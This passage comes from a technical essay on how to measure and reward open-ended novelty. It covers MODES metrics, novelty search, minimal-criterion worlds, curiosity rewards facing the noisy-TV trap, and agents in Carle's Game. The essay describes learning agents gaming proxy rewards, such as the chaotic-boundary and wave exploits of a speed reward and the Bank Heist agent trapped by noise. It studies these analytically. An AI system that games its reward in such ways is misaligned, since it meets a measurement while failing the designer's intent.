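- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the persistent genomes, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each. It is high when many different genomes coexist in similar numbers.

These measures handle several kinds of trivial output correctly. A population that switches between two genomes as its environment alternates scores on the change measure at every switch, but it stops scoring on novelty once both genomes have been recorded. A hundred random bits that have no effect on fitness add nothing to the complexity score, although they would add a hundred bits to the genome's compressed length. However, a fragile genome, which any alteration would damage, can appear more complex than a robust genome that does the same job. Dolson and colleagues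 suggest removing several sites at once to detect this.

The persistence filter can discard a useful mutation if the lineage dies out within t generations, for example because a fitter competitor appears soon afterwards. It can also keep lineages that survived by luck. Even if parents are chosen at random, some individual in each generation is an ancestor of everyone alive much later, so at least one genome always passes the filter unless the population dies out.

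A longer filter lets fewer lucky lineages through. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, one member of the starting population becomes the ancestor of all living organisms after 2N generations on average. This time varies a lot between runs, so t would have to be several times N to make lucky survival of extra lineages rare. Selection shortens this time. In tests with Avida, a world of self-replicating computer programs, Dolson and colleagues found that t = N was generally adequate. With that filter, change averaged about 1 in an environment with only one niche, where one genome at a time should dominate. Shorter filters gave much more variable results.

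Dolson and colleagues also tested MODES on the 20-bit genomes. Although seven in eight offspring were mutants, novelty had fallen to zero by the end of the baseline runs, as it should when a population has settled on a peak. Complexity reached its maximum of 20 and stayed there. When they lengthened the genome to 100 bits, it reached 100. The ecology metric rose above 1 only when organisms lost fitness for being similar to others, which was the only condition that rewarded coexistence.

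The results for mutation rate are harder to interpret. A higher rate gave more novelty even after filtering, and so did a smaller population, where luck matters more. Dolson and colleagues attribute the first effect to more mutations helping a population cross valleys between fitness peaks, and the second to a small population taking longer to discover the available genomes. Noise that gets through the filter would also produce both effects. A shadow run at each setting could separate the explanations, and Dolson and colleagues call for a comparison of the two filters. They regard the drift that gets through as mostly an advantage, because drift is part of evolution. That view is reasonable when the measure is used to describe a population, but less so when a search maximises it.

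### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, did use novelty to steer a search. Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores fitness and lets the candidates with the most unusual behaviour reproduce. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to the k nearest behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

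where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behaviour among the current population and an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The designer chooses the distance, which could be the distance between two end positions or, in later work, between the vectors that a vision model assigns to two images. Because the score compares behaviours and not genomes, a mutation without a visible effect earns nothing.

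Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search should produce increasing complexity because there are only so many simple ways to behave. The archive stores the ones that the search has tried, so repeating them earns little reward, and eventually the only way to do something new is to do something more complex. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) gives the example of a two-legged robot that starts out by falling over. Falling in a new way earns a reward at first, but after a few ways of falling the robot has to stay up for a while to do something different, and in the end it has to walk.

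Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A neural network controls each robot, and the robot's final position counts as its behaviour. The networks evolve under NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a reward for ending close to the goal. The maze has dead ends near the goal, which trap a search that follows this reward. They then removed two walls so that robots could leave the maze and travel through empty space.

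| Hard maze | Novelty search | Reward for closeness to goal | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclosed | 39 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the open maze, the success rate of novelty search fell from 97.5% to 5%, not significantly better than goal-based search. A robot can end up somewhere new without any skill, by leaving in a slightly different direction from all earlier ones. Learning to avoid walls is no more novel than that. The argument that novelty search leads to increasing complexity depends mainly on simple behaviours running out, and here they do not. Lehman and Stanley expected this result and conclude that in some domains novelty search needs limits on the possible behaviours.

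A large space of behaviours does not always make novelty search fail, though. In another experiment in the enclosed maze, they recorded a robot's position 200 times per run, so 400 numbers described its behaviour. A robot could now earn novelty by meandering differently on the way to the same place, yet the search solved the maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to the fact that NEAT starts with small networks and erratic movement generally takes a larger one, so the search reaches useful regular behaviours first.

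That protection depends on how the search encodes its candidates. In cellular automata, disorder doesn't require a more complex rule. The chaotic rule Seeds (B2/S) is shorter to write than Conway's Game of Life (B3/S23), so a search that tried simple rules first would still reach noisy ones early.

The experiments are also better evidence that novelty search can solve mazes than that it increases complexity. On an easier maze, which both methods always solved, the networks from novelty search had 24.6 connections on average, compared with 66.7 for the goal-based search. Lehman and Stanley suggest that novelty search climbs "the ladder of complexity more efficiently". The comparison shows that it finds compact solutions, but it doesn't show that behaviour would keep getting more complex if the search continued.

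### A minimal criterion

Lehman and Stanley introduced minimal criteria novelty search in 2010 to address the open maze problem. A candidate must show some basic competence, such as staying inside the maze, before it can be selected for novelty. Candidates that wander off into empty space then cannot be selected, however unusual their end positions.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) studies how strict the criterion should be, using Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. A creature has to move to a spot where the ground's colours match its body closely enough and then plant itself there. Every creature that does this gets an offspring, and its body becomes part of the ground for later creatures. Chromaria has no score for novelty or fitness, so the experiment isolates the effect of the criterion.

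They ran the world 50 times, each for 350,000 reproductions, with three levels of required match and a control in which every creature reproduced no matter what it did. To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 bins. They counted the bins filled over a whole run and, every 250 reproductions, the separate clusters of neighbouring bins filled by the current parents.

| Required match | Runs | Bins filled, of 216 | Mean number of clusters |
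| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

With the strictest criterion, the creatures stayed close to the first magenta and blue ancestor and the world hardly changed. At 87.5%, the population explored most of the colour space in an orderly way, and at 75% it showed the widest range of behaviours. In all three cases, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over time.

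Without a criterion, that share fell to zero. The creatures stopped even trying to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded, and many crashed into walls. Since only planted creatures leave a mark on the ground, the visible world stopped changing. Yet this control filled as many bins as any other setting and had the most clusters, probably because the creatures' colours kept mutating while nothing depended on them. If a search used filled bins as its proxy score, the dead world would therefore score as well as any other setting, and if it used the number of clusters, the dead world would score highest.

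Soros, Cheney and Stanley conclude that open-ended evolution needs a criterion that is neither trivial nor too strict. Their evidence comes from one world and three hand-picked thresholds, and they relied partly on screenshots and videos to tell orderly variety from chaos. Anyone using a different world would have to find the right strictness again and look at the results to judge it.

### Passing the tests without being interesting

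A minimal criterion excludes incompetent candidates but can still admit dull ones. Lehman and Stanley note that after novelty search reaches the goal in a maze, it can continue for a long time by producing controllers that stop at slightly different points. Each controller's behavior is new, and reaching some of the points may take a complex network, but a person watching would see a robot drive through a maze and stop. They conclude that "functional complexity alone is not interesting."

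The activity statistics have a similar problem. Channon's simulated world, Geb, passes the test for unbounded evolution, but Lehman and Stanley say that Geb and other systems that pass do not appear to reach the diversity or complexity of nature. Dolson and colleagues, citing Carlo Maley's 1999 work, say it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the most open-ended class without matching what people mean by open-endedness.

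Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (For the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, summarises a 2019 article in which Arend Hintze presented a simple evolving system and claimed that it satisfies every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. A research note, *Intrinsic evolution and open-endedness*, calls the system "rather boring". Hintze concluded that complexity and diversity are the crucial features, and that researchers should define them properly instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

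A simple system of this kind (an illustration, not Hintze's own) could use an endless fixed list of coin tosses and let organisms evolve strings of bits that can grow without limit. An organism's fitness is the number of bits at the start of its string that match the list. Occasionally a mutation adds another correct bit and the mutant's descendants take over, so the population does nothing but memorise more of a random list. Novelty never stops, because each winner is new. Complexity also rises forever, because changing any matched bit reduces fitness, which makes every matched bit informative. A shadow run would not expose the system either, because random strings match the list for only one bit on average. If a new list occasionally opened a new niche, diversity would grow too.

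All of this novelty is adaptive, so filters against mutation noise correctly let it through. The randomness is now in the environment, and the organisms benefit from copying it. Separating adaptation from chance is therefore necessary for a good score, but it doesn't show whether the adaptations are worth having.

One reply to Hintze's argument is that Dolson and colleagues had already, a year earlier, described their measures as probably necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and proposed adding others as researchers agree on them. Their next candidate was the potential for major transitions, in which separate organisms combine into a new kind of individual, as cells did in the evolution of animals. The illustration above would fail that test, although someone could presumably build another dull system that passes. Another reply comes from Taylor, who supports the search for precise definitions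 of complexity and diversity but defends open-endedness as a research goal in its own right.

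## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. This works badly when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze may never get there by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience. The best-known intrinsic reward is the agent's prediction error, which is usually high in places it hasn't visited. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991, as Bhaskara and Wang (2026) recount in *Curiosity-Critic*.

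In the version that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) use in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees an observation xₜ, such as a frame of a game, and takes an action aₜ.
2. A network f, the forward model, predicts the features of the next observation from xₜ and aₜ. The features are a list of numbers φ(x) that another network computes from an image x.
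3. The next observation arrives, and the reward is the squared error ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².
4. The program trains f to make this error smaller, and trains the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make it larger.

The policy takes the agent to places where f predicts badly. The observations from those places improve f, so the reward there falls and the agent moves on.

This works surprisingly well in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, without access to the game score, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one type of feature, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sends them back to the start of the game, which they can already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works here because designers lay out games to lead players from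 one new thing to the next.

The method fails when the next observation is partly random, because even a perfect forward model then makes errors. The reward never falls to zero, and the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can find. Burda and colleagues add that a deterministic process has the same effect if it is too complicated for the forward model to predict. Rule 30 over 48 steps would be one such process.

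### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen this failure in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. They started from a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in which the agent can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With the curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

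They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switches it to a random channel. They compared two types of features, with and without the television:

- Random features come from a network with random weights that nobody trains. They preserve a bit of everything in the image.
- Inverse dynamics features come from a network trained on a different task, which is to work out from two successive observations which action the agent took between them. They are supposed to preserve only what the agent can affect.

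Without the television, agents learned to reach the goal with either type. With it, learning was drastically slower for both, though agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs. The learning curves average only three runs, so it is hard to say how often agents escape. The reward at the goal also gave these agents a reason to leave the television, which an agent with curiosity alone would lack.

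A television with only a few channels is enough to cause the problem, because an agent that has seen every channel a thousand times still can't predict which one comes next. Under squared error, its best prediction is the average of all the channels' features, and the remaining error is their variance. A coin toss would cause the same problem, and a version of it comes up in language-model training when a task amounts to guessing a coin flip.

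### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four sources of prediction error:

- Lack of data: the predictor has seen few similar examples.
- Randomness: the right answer varies even when the input is the same.
- An unsuitable model: the input lacks necessary information, or the model is too limited to fit the answer.
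- Failed training: a good enough predictor exists, but the training process doesn't find it.

Lack of data is the only source of prediction error that is a reason to explore. Random network distillation removes randomness and unsuitable models as sources of error by changing what the network has to predict. One network, the target, has fixed random weights. A second network, the predictor, is trained to reproduce the target's output for the same observation, and its error is the reward. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is no randomness in what the predictor has to match. The predictor can also have the same architecture as the target, in which case some setting of its weights would match the target exactly.

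Imperfect training still causes some of the error, and the method needs this. With enough examples, perfect training would give the predictor the same weights as the target, and the reward would be zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never seen. To check that this doesn't happen in practice, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples rose, so the error is a rough measure of how often the predictor has been trained on something similar.

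Agents with only this reward found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best agents, which also received the game score, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

The method should deal well with a television that has few channels, since the predictor soon learns the target's output for each picture and the reward disappears. A screen of white noise is harder, because each frame is new. The answer is no longer random, but the input still is, so there is always a lack of data. A screen of only 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible frames. (Chaotic cellular automata, to which researchers have also applied random network distillation, supply new frames just as freely.)

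Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) confirmed the weakness in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. They added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaces the next frame with pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Random network distillation explored well without this action but poorly with it. They conclude that the method remains vulnerable when the trap contains many new states.

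### Learning progress

Another way to ignore noise is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991 too. Bhaskara and Wang write the simplest version as

r = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁),

where e is the error on the latest transition, θₜ is the model before it trains on that transition, and θₜ₊₁ is the model afterwards.

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of compression. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), data are beautiful to an observer who can compress them well, but beauty the observer already knows is boring. Interestingness is the first derivative of beauty, the rate at which the observer's compression improves. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) argues that this one drive explains the curiosity of infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians.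 An agent with this drive gets a reward equal to the number of bits its improved compressor saves on everything the agent has seen so far.

An agent that watches a glider on one of the earlier 64 by 64 grids for a hundred steps and encodes each frame separately needs about 5,300 bits. Once it discovers the rule, it needs only about 80. The discovery therefore saves about 5,200 bits, and after that the glider offers no further savings. Fresh noise never takes less than one bit per cell, however much the agent learns.

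Noise can still bring a reward once. If the compressor initially gives each cell a 1% chance of being alive, it needs 3.33 bits per cell to encode noise, or about 13,600 bits per frame. Once it learns that the cells are fair coin tosses, it needs only 4,096. This reduction on a single frame is larger than the total reduction from discovering the glider. The agent is rewarded for it only once, but a short run could end before the agent moves on from the noise.

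The contrast with raw error is easy to calculate in Bhaskara and Wang's test environment, a 30 by 30 grid on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Each cell in the left half always shows the same 200 bits, while each cell in the right half shows 200 new random bits on every visit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network predicts the bits from the cell's position, and the error is the Euclidean distance between the prediction and the bits. The best prediction for a random cell is 0.5 for every bit. Each bit is then off by 0.5, so the error is √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07 on every visit.

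Suppose the model starts by predicting 0.5 everywhere, each visit to a fixed cell halves the error there, and the program measures progress on fresh observations:

| Visit | Raw error, fixed cell | Raw error, random cell | Progress, fixed cell | Progress, random cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 7.07 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 7.07 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7.07 | 0.01 | 0 |
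| Total over all visits | 14.14 | no limit | 7.07 | 0 |

With raw error, the random cell is the better choice from the second visit on. With learning progress it never is.

The simple formula above doesn't meet the condition about fresh observations, because it tests the model on the same bits that the model has just trained on. If a model stores a separate prediction for each cell and moves it halfway towards whatever it sees, its error on those bits halves whether they are noise or not, so a random cell gives a reward of about 3.5 or more on every visit. In general, a model that moves its predictions by a fraction α gives a reward of exactly α times the raw error, so the agent would choose the same cells as it would if the reward were the raw error itself. Bhaskara and Wang's network shares its weights between cells and doesn't follow this rule exactly. Even so, their agent with this reward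 spent only 32% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, less than the 43% of an agent that moved at random.

A reward for learning progress also depends on how fast the learner improves. The language models that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 54 improved slowly, so each update would have brought a small reward that chance variation could easily hide. Measuring progress takes extra computation too, which is why Burda and colleagues preferred random network distillation.

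Not everything learnable is worth learning. The program generated the fixed patterns on Bhaskara and Wang's grid at random and then kept them, so an agent that does perfectly there has only memorised random bits. The same reward would also encourage the agent in *OMNI* that keeps rearranging silverware.

### Features limited to what the agent can affect

Inverse dynamics features, one of the two types in the maze experiment, remove noise before it reaches the forward model. If a television in the background flickers on its own, its picture doesn't help the feature network infer which action the agent took, so the network can leave the picture out and the forward model never has to predict it.

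If the agent holds the remote control, a sudden change on the screen is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the features have to include something about the screen. A single bit for "the picture changed" would be enough, but training doesn't penalise the network for also keeping the rest of the picture. This explains why these features failed in the maze. They failed again when Mavor-Parker and colleagues added the picture action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders.

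Burda and colleagues warn that limiting the features may also leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The forward model then makes no errors about those things, so the agent gets no reward for exploring them.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the whole picture but estimate how noisy each part of it is. Their forward model has two outputs for each pixel, a prediction ŝ and a variance σ̂², which is its estimate of how far off the prediction will be. The reward is the average over all pixels of

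(s − ŝ)² − η σ̂²,

where s is the pixel's actual value and η is a weight that the designer chooses. An error that the model expected therefore brings little or no reward.

A model could reduce its training loss by declaring everything noisy, so the loss includes a charge for high variance. For each pixel it is

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²,

and for a given average squared error E, this is smallest when σ̂² = E/λ. With η = λ = 1, the reward for pure noise is then zero on average. For Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, though, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used λ = 1 and η = 2, which makes the average reward for noise −E. So these agents didn't merely ignore noise, they had a reason to avoid it.

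The calculation also shows the method's main weakness. The variance adapts to the prediction's current error, whether that error comes from noise or from ignorance. If the variance output learns faster than the prediction, the curiosity reward fades while the agent still has something to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not subtract exactly the right errors, and that variance estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar data, which is the kind of data an exploring agent looks for.

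In grid worlds with four or six rooms, an action that filled about half of the agent's view with noise greatly reduced the number of states that a raw-error agent visited, but hardly affected the agent that subtracts noise. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the noise-subtracting agent did better than raw error, inverse dynamics features and random network distillation when the picture action was available, but worse than the last two when it wasn't.

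They also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with inverse dynamics features learned to leave and return repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze and scored less.

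### Hindsight representations

In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) ask whether an outcome makes sense afterwards, rather than whether the agent could have predicted it. In their example, you bet that a hidden die shows six, and you lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but you can now infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, and given that, the loss follows from the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't have made this inference, and would learn something from betting again.

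Their method uses three networks. A generator takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a vector z that should contain only the random part of what happened. A reconstructor then predicts the outcome from the state, the action and z, and its error is the main part of the reward. If z copied the whole outcome, every error would be zero, so a third network, the critic, is trained to tell whether a given z belongs to a given state and action or comes from some other transition. The more z reveals about the state and action, the larger the penalty, which also counts towards the agent's reward.

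Bhaskara and Wang's grid can illustrate this, although they didn't test the method on it. In the random half, z can hold all 200 bits without revealing which cell the agent is on, so the error and the penalty both fall to zero. In the fixed half, a z that held the pattern would identify the cell and incur the penalty. The reconstructor has to learn the pattern to avoid both the error and the penalty, and the agent gets a reward until then.

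The critic is the weak point because it can underestimate the dependence. Jarrett and colleagues prove that its estimate never exceeds the true value, and equals it only with an optimal critic and unlimited comparison samples. A poor critic will miss some copying, so the agent gets too little reward for things it could still learn.

The hindsight method was tested on top of BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity algorithm that rewards prediction error. In a small maze with an action that adds random pixels to the view, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly. The noise also made random network distillation do much worse, but the hindsight version explored as well as it did without the noise. The tests in Montezuma's Revenge used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one. With only the curiosity reward, BYOL-Explore made no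 progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. These results are averages of three runs, and a wider test on ten hard games used one run each.

In Bank Heist, the hindsight version scored far more points than BYOL-Explore, and Jarrett and colleagues take the score as a sign of exploration. But in an experiment by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the trapped agent had the higher score. A high score in this game therefore doesn't show that an agent has escaped the trap, and a direct count of the places visited would have been better evidence.

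### Nine agents on a half-random grid

Bhaskara and Wang's own method, Curiosity-Critic, starts from the total progress on everything the agent has seen. After each training update, one could add up the fall in error on every transition so far. Over a whole run, most of the terms cancel, leaving for each visit the error at that time minus the error on the same transition at the end of training. If the model ends up learning everything it can, that final error is the irreducible error.

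Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a small network (again called a critic) learns to predict it. Its training target is the error that remains just after the model has trained on a cell. Bhaskara and Wang expect this to be easier than predicting the bits, because the critic only has to learn how hard a cell is. On random cells, its estimate came within 5% of 7.07 after 400 steps. If the estimate were 5% too low, the agent would still get a reward of about 0.35 on every random cell, which is more than it gets from a fixed cell it has completely learned.

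They compared this reward with seven others and with random movement, in five runs of 35,000 steps each. The agent started on the random side, next to the boundary. The table gives the model's mean error on the fixed half at the end of training (lower is better) and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in that half.

| Reward | Final error, mean ± standard deviation | Time in fixed half |
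| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation on the bits | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Visit count, 1/√N | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Error minus critic (lookup table) | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
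| Error minus critic (network) | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Error minus true floor | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

The raw-error agent ended up with a model no better than an untrained one. Random network distillation did almost as badly when its input was the bits, but it was the best of the older methods when its input was the agent's position. The agent soon runs out of new positions because there are only 900, while the random half keeps producing new bits. A designer who knows which part of the observation is noise can therefore avoid the problem by leaving that part out of the input, but in most environments nobody knows this beforehand.

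Every run with the network critic ended with a lower error than every run with random network distillation on the position. The network critic reached an error of 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on the position and 34,400 for one-step learning progress. The lookup table ended with an error nearly as low as the network critic's, but took 25,300 steps to reach 3.0 because it learns about each cell separately.

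Random movement does unusually well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts beside the fixed half, so it soon wanders in. Bhaskara and Wang point out that random movement would do far worse in a maze. One-step learning progress might beat it there.

The time each agent spent in the fixed half doesn't fully explain its error, though Bhaskara and Wang blame the visit-count agent's result on the time it spent on random cells. That agent spent more time in the fixed half than a randomly moving one but ended up with more than twice the error, while the agent with the lookup table spent less time there and did much better. The order in which an agent visits the cells may also matter, since the model trains on one cell at a time and could forget earlier ones.

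### Tests in larger environments

Bhaskara and Wang have tested their method only on this grid and name Atari games and three-dimensional environments as the next step. Hou, An and Du (2025) had already tried a related method in such environments in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the forward model at intervals. A second network learns to predict the error that the previous version of the model would make, and the reward is

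r = (predicted log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version).

The current version is tested on each observation before it trains on it, so memorising noise doesn't count as progress. On noise, the two terms are equal on average.

Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, the amount that new data change the model's beliefs, and that under certain conditions the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, because a transition with less information gain could still bring a larger reward. Because the reward uses a logarithm, a fall in error from 0.01 to 0.005 also brings as much reward as a fall from 1 to 0.5, so an agent could keep refining predictions that are already almost perfect. This may not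 matter much in practice. In a test with handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues.

The clearest comparison uses Mountain Car, a simple control task in which the car's state is its position and speed. Hou and colleagues divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers.

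| Method | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Subtracting expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method in the second row rewards an agent for reaching places where several forward models make different predictions. Given enough noise to train on, the models should all learn to predict its average and so give the same predictions. However, this method requires training several models, and Jarrett and colleagues warn that such models often converge on the same outputs too early.

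The table supports the earlier arguments about inverse dynamics features, which went from nearly the best result to the worst once the agent could trigger noise. The table is weaker evidence for Learning Progress Monitoring. Its lead over disagreement is 6 percentage points in five runs, and if the reported spreads of 14.6 and 5.0 are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. Without noise, disagreement was clearly better than Learning Progress Monitoring. The method that subtracts noise did badly even without noise, which suggests that it didn't suit the task or that its settings were poor.

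In a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states and full colour images, Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states in both noisy versions, with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph appeared each time the agent idled. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states reached slightly more, with 1,276 states to about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. On Atari games with the same kind of idle action, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons and lost less than 5% of its score to the noise. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Bhaskara and Wang included hindsight representations in their comparisons.

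## Agents rewarded for motion and novelty in Carle's Game

Carle's Game is a contest in which a learning agent acts inside a cellular automaton. Davis built it on the simulator for Life-like rules. The agent sees the whole grid, by default 128 by 128 cells with opposite edges joined. At each step it picks cells to toggle in a central action area, 64 by 64 by default, and then the rule updates the whole grid. If the agent toggles every cell in the action area at once, the simulator clears the grid.

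Contestants have to add their own rewards, and Davis supplied several to start from:

- The autoencoder reward is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the grids the agent produces.
- The distillation reward is the predictor's error in random network distillation.
- The speed reward is the distance the centre of mass of the live cells moves in one step. Davis intended it to favour gliders and other spaceships, which are patterns that travel.
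- The corner reward pays for live cells in one corner of the grid and charges for live cells in two others.

The corner reward sets an ordinary goal, and the other three are proxies for interestingness. Davis didn't trust such scores to pick a winner. *Alpha release* (2021), a post on the contest's blog, lists three test runs of a random baseline, scored with a weighted sum of the four rewards then available. The averages per step were 0.268, 0.301 and 0.269, so chance alone put one run 12% above another. According to the post, people would do the judging and use the scores only to explore the results and break ties.

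### How network design changes what counts as new

A puffer is a moving pattern that leaves debris behind it. Davis ran one under the rule B368/S245, called Morley or Move, and recorded the autoencoder and distillation novelty rewards. The distillation reward jumped when the puffer left by one edge and came back at the opposite one, but the autoencoder reward did not.

The autoencoder is fully convolutional. It applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a pattern gets the same error wherever it is. The distillation networks end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for separate positions, so a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar place can still cause a large error. The puffer itself had not changed, because the rule treats the joined edges like any other part of the grid. The edge exists only in the square image that the network receives.

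Neither including position in a novelty reward nor ignoring it works in every case. If position counts, a glider can earn the reward just by travelling. If it doesn't, the network soon learns the glider's few shapes, but an agent that builds a large machine out of familiar parts also earns little reward for how it arranged them.

*Prediction, Surprise, and Noisy TVs* (2021), another post on the contest's blog, describes two rewards based on a network that predicts the grid five steps ahead. One rises as the prediction improves, and the other as it gets worse. The reward for good prediction was higher for a single glider than for a field of still and oscillating patterns, even though that field only alternated between two frames. The network predicts empty cells almost perfectly but is slightly off on and near live ones, so a nearly empty grid scores well. A blank grid would score even higher,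 because even an untrained network without bias terms predicts it perfectly.

The reward for bad prediction favours chaotic grids, and it also stayed high long after a spreading, coral-like pattern had frozen. Small errors on live cells can explain this. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for every live cell and is exact elsewhere. Each live cell then adds a squared error of 0.01, so a frozen pattern with 5,000 live cells earns a thousand times as much reward as a glider with five. In Davis's example, the reward eventually fell when the network trained on batches of 16 steps, but it never fell with batches of two. The post suggests adding a threshold, which would remove these small errors by rounding predictions to 0 or 1 before they are scored.

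### Gliders from agents that act once

Davis's main experiment combined the speed and distillation rewards under B368/S245. Davis trained the agents with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples parameter settings from a normal distribution and shifts the distribution towards the settings that score best.

The simplest agent, Toggle, acts only on the first step, so it only sets the starting pattern. It found several patterns that produce gliders and one that produces a puffer. In preliminary runs with smaller populations and only the speed reward, Toggle often found nothing that moved. Because both the population size and the reward differed, those runs don't show that the novelty reward made the difference.

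The other two agents, CARLA and HARLI, keep acting throughout the run. CARLA's policy is itself a cellular automaton, with continuous values in place of on and off. HARLI's is similar, but evolution sets the rules by which its network changes its own weights as it acts. These agents found three ways to earn the speed reward without a pattern that could travel by itself.

### Why the three exploits pay

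The speed reward treats every live cell inside the action area as if it were at the centre of the grid, presumably to stop agents from earning a reward by drawing a moving shape directly. As a result, a cell just outside the area counts as about 33 cells from the centre, while its neighbour just inside counts as zero.

A glider in the Game of Life travels at √2/4 ≈ 0.35 cells per step. When it leaves the action area, the measured centre of mass jumps by at least 32 cells, which adds as much reward as 90 steps of flight. When it crosses the joined edges, its measured position jumps by 128 cells, which adds as much as about 360 steps. Much of the reward for even the intended behaviour therefore comes from the way the program measures position.

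In the chaotic boundary exploit, the agent keeps toggling cells near the edge of its area, which makes live cells appear and disappear just outside. Suppose 100 live cells balance around the centre and one more appears 33 cells away. The centre of mass moves by 33/101 ≈ 0.33 cells, which earns the agent about as much reward as one step of a glider. When the extra cell dies, the centre of mass moves back and the agent gets the same reward again. The changes have to be uneven, since matching changes on opposite sides would cancel.

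The wave exploit relies on the B3 part of the rule, under which a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive. The agent switches on a straight line of cells at the edge of its area. Each dead cell next to the line, except at its ends, has exactly three live neighbours, so a new line forms one row further out. The front moves at one cell per step, nearly three times as fast as a glider. It loses one cell at each end per step, so a line of 64 cells lasts about 32 steps, just enough to reach the edge of the default grid.

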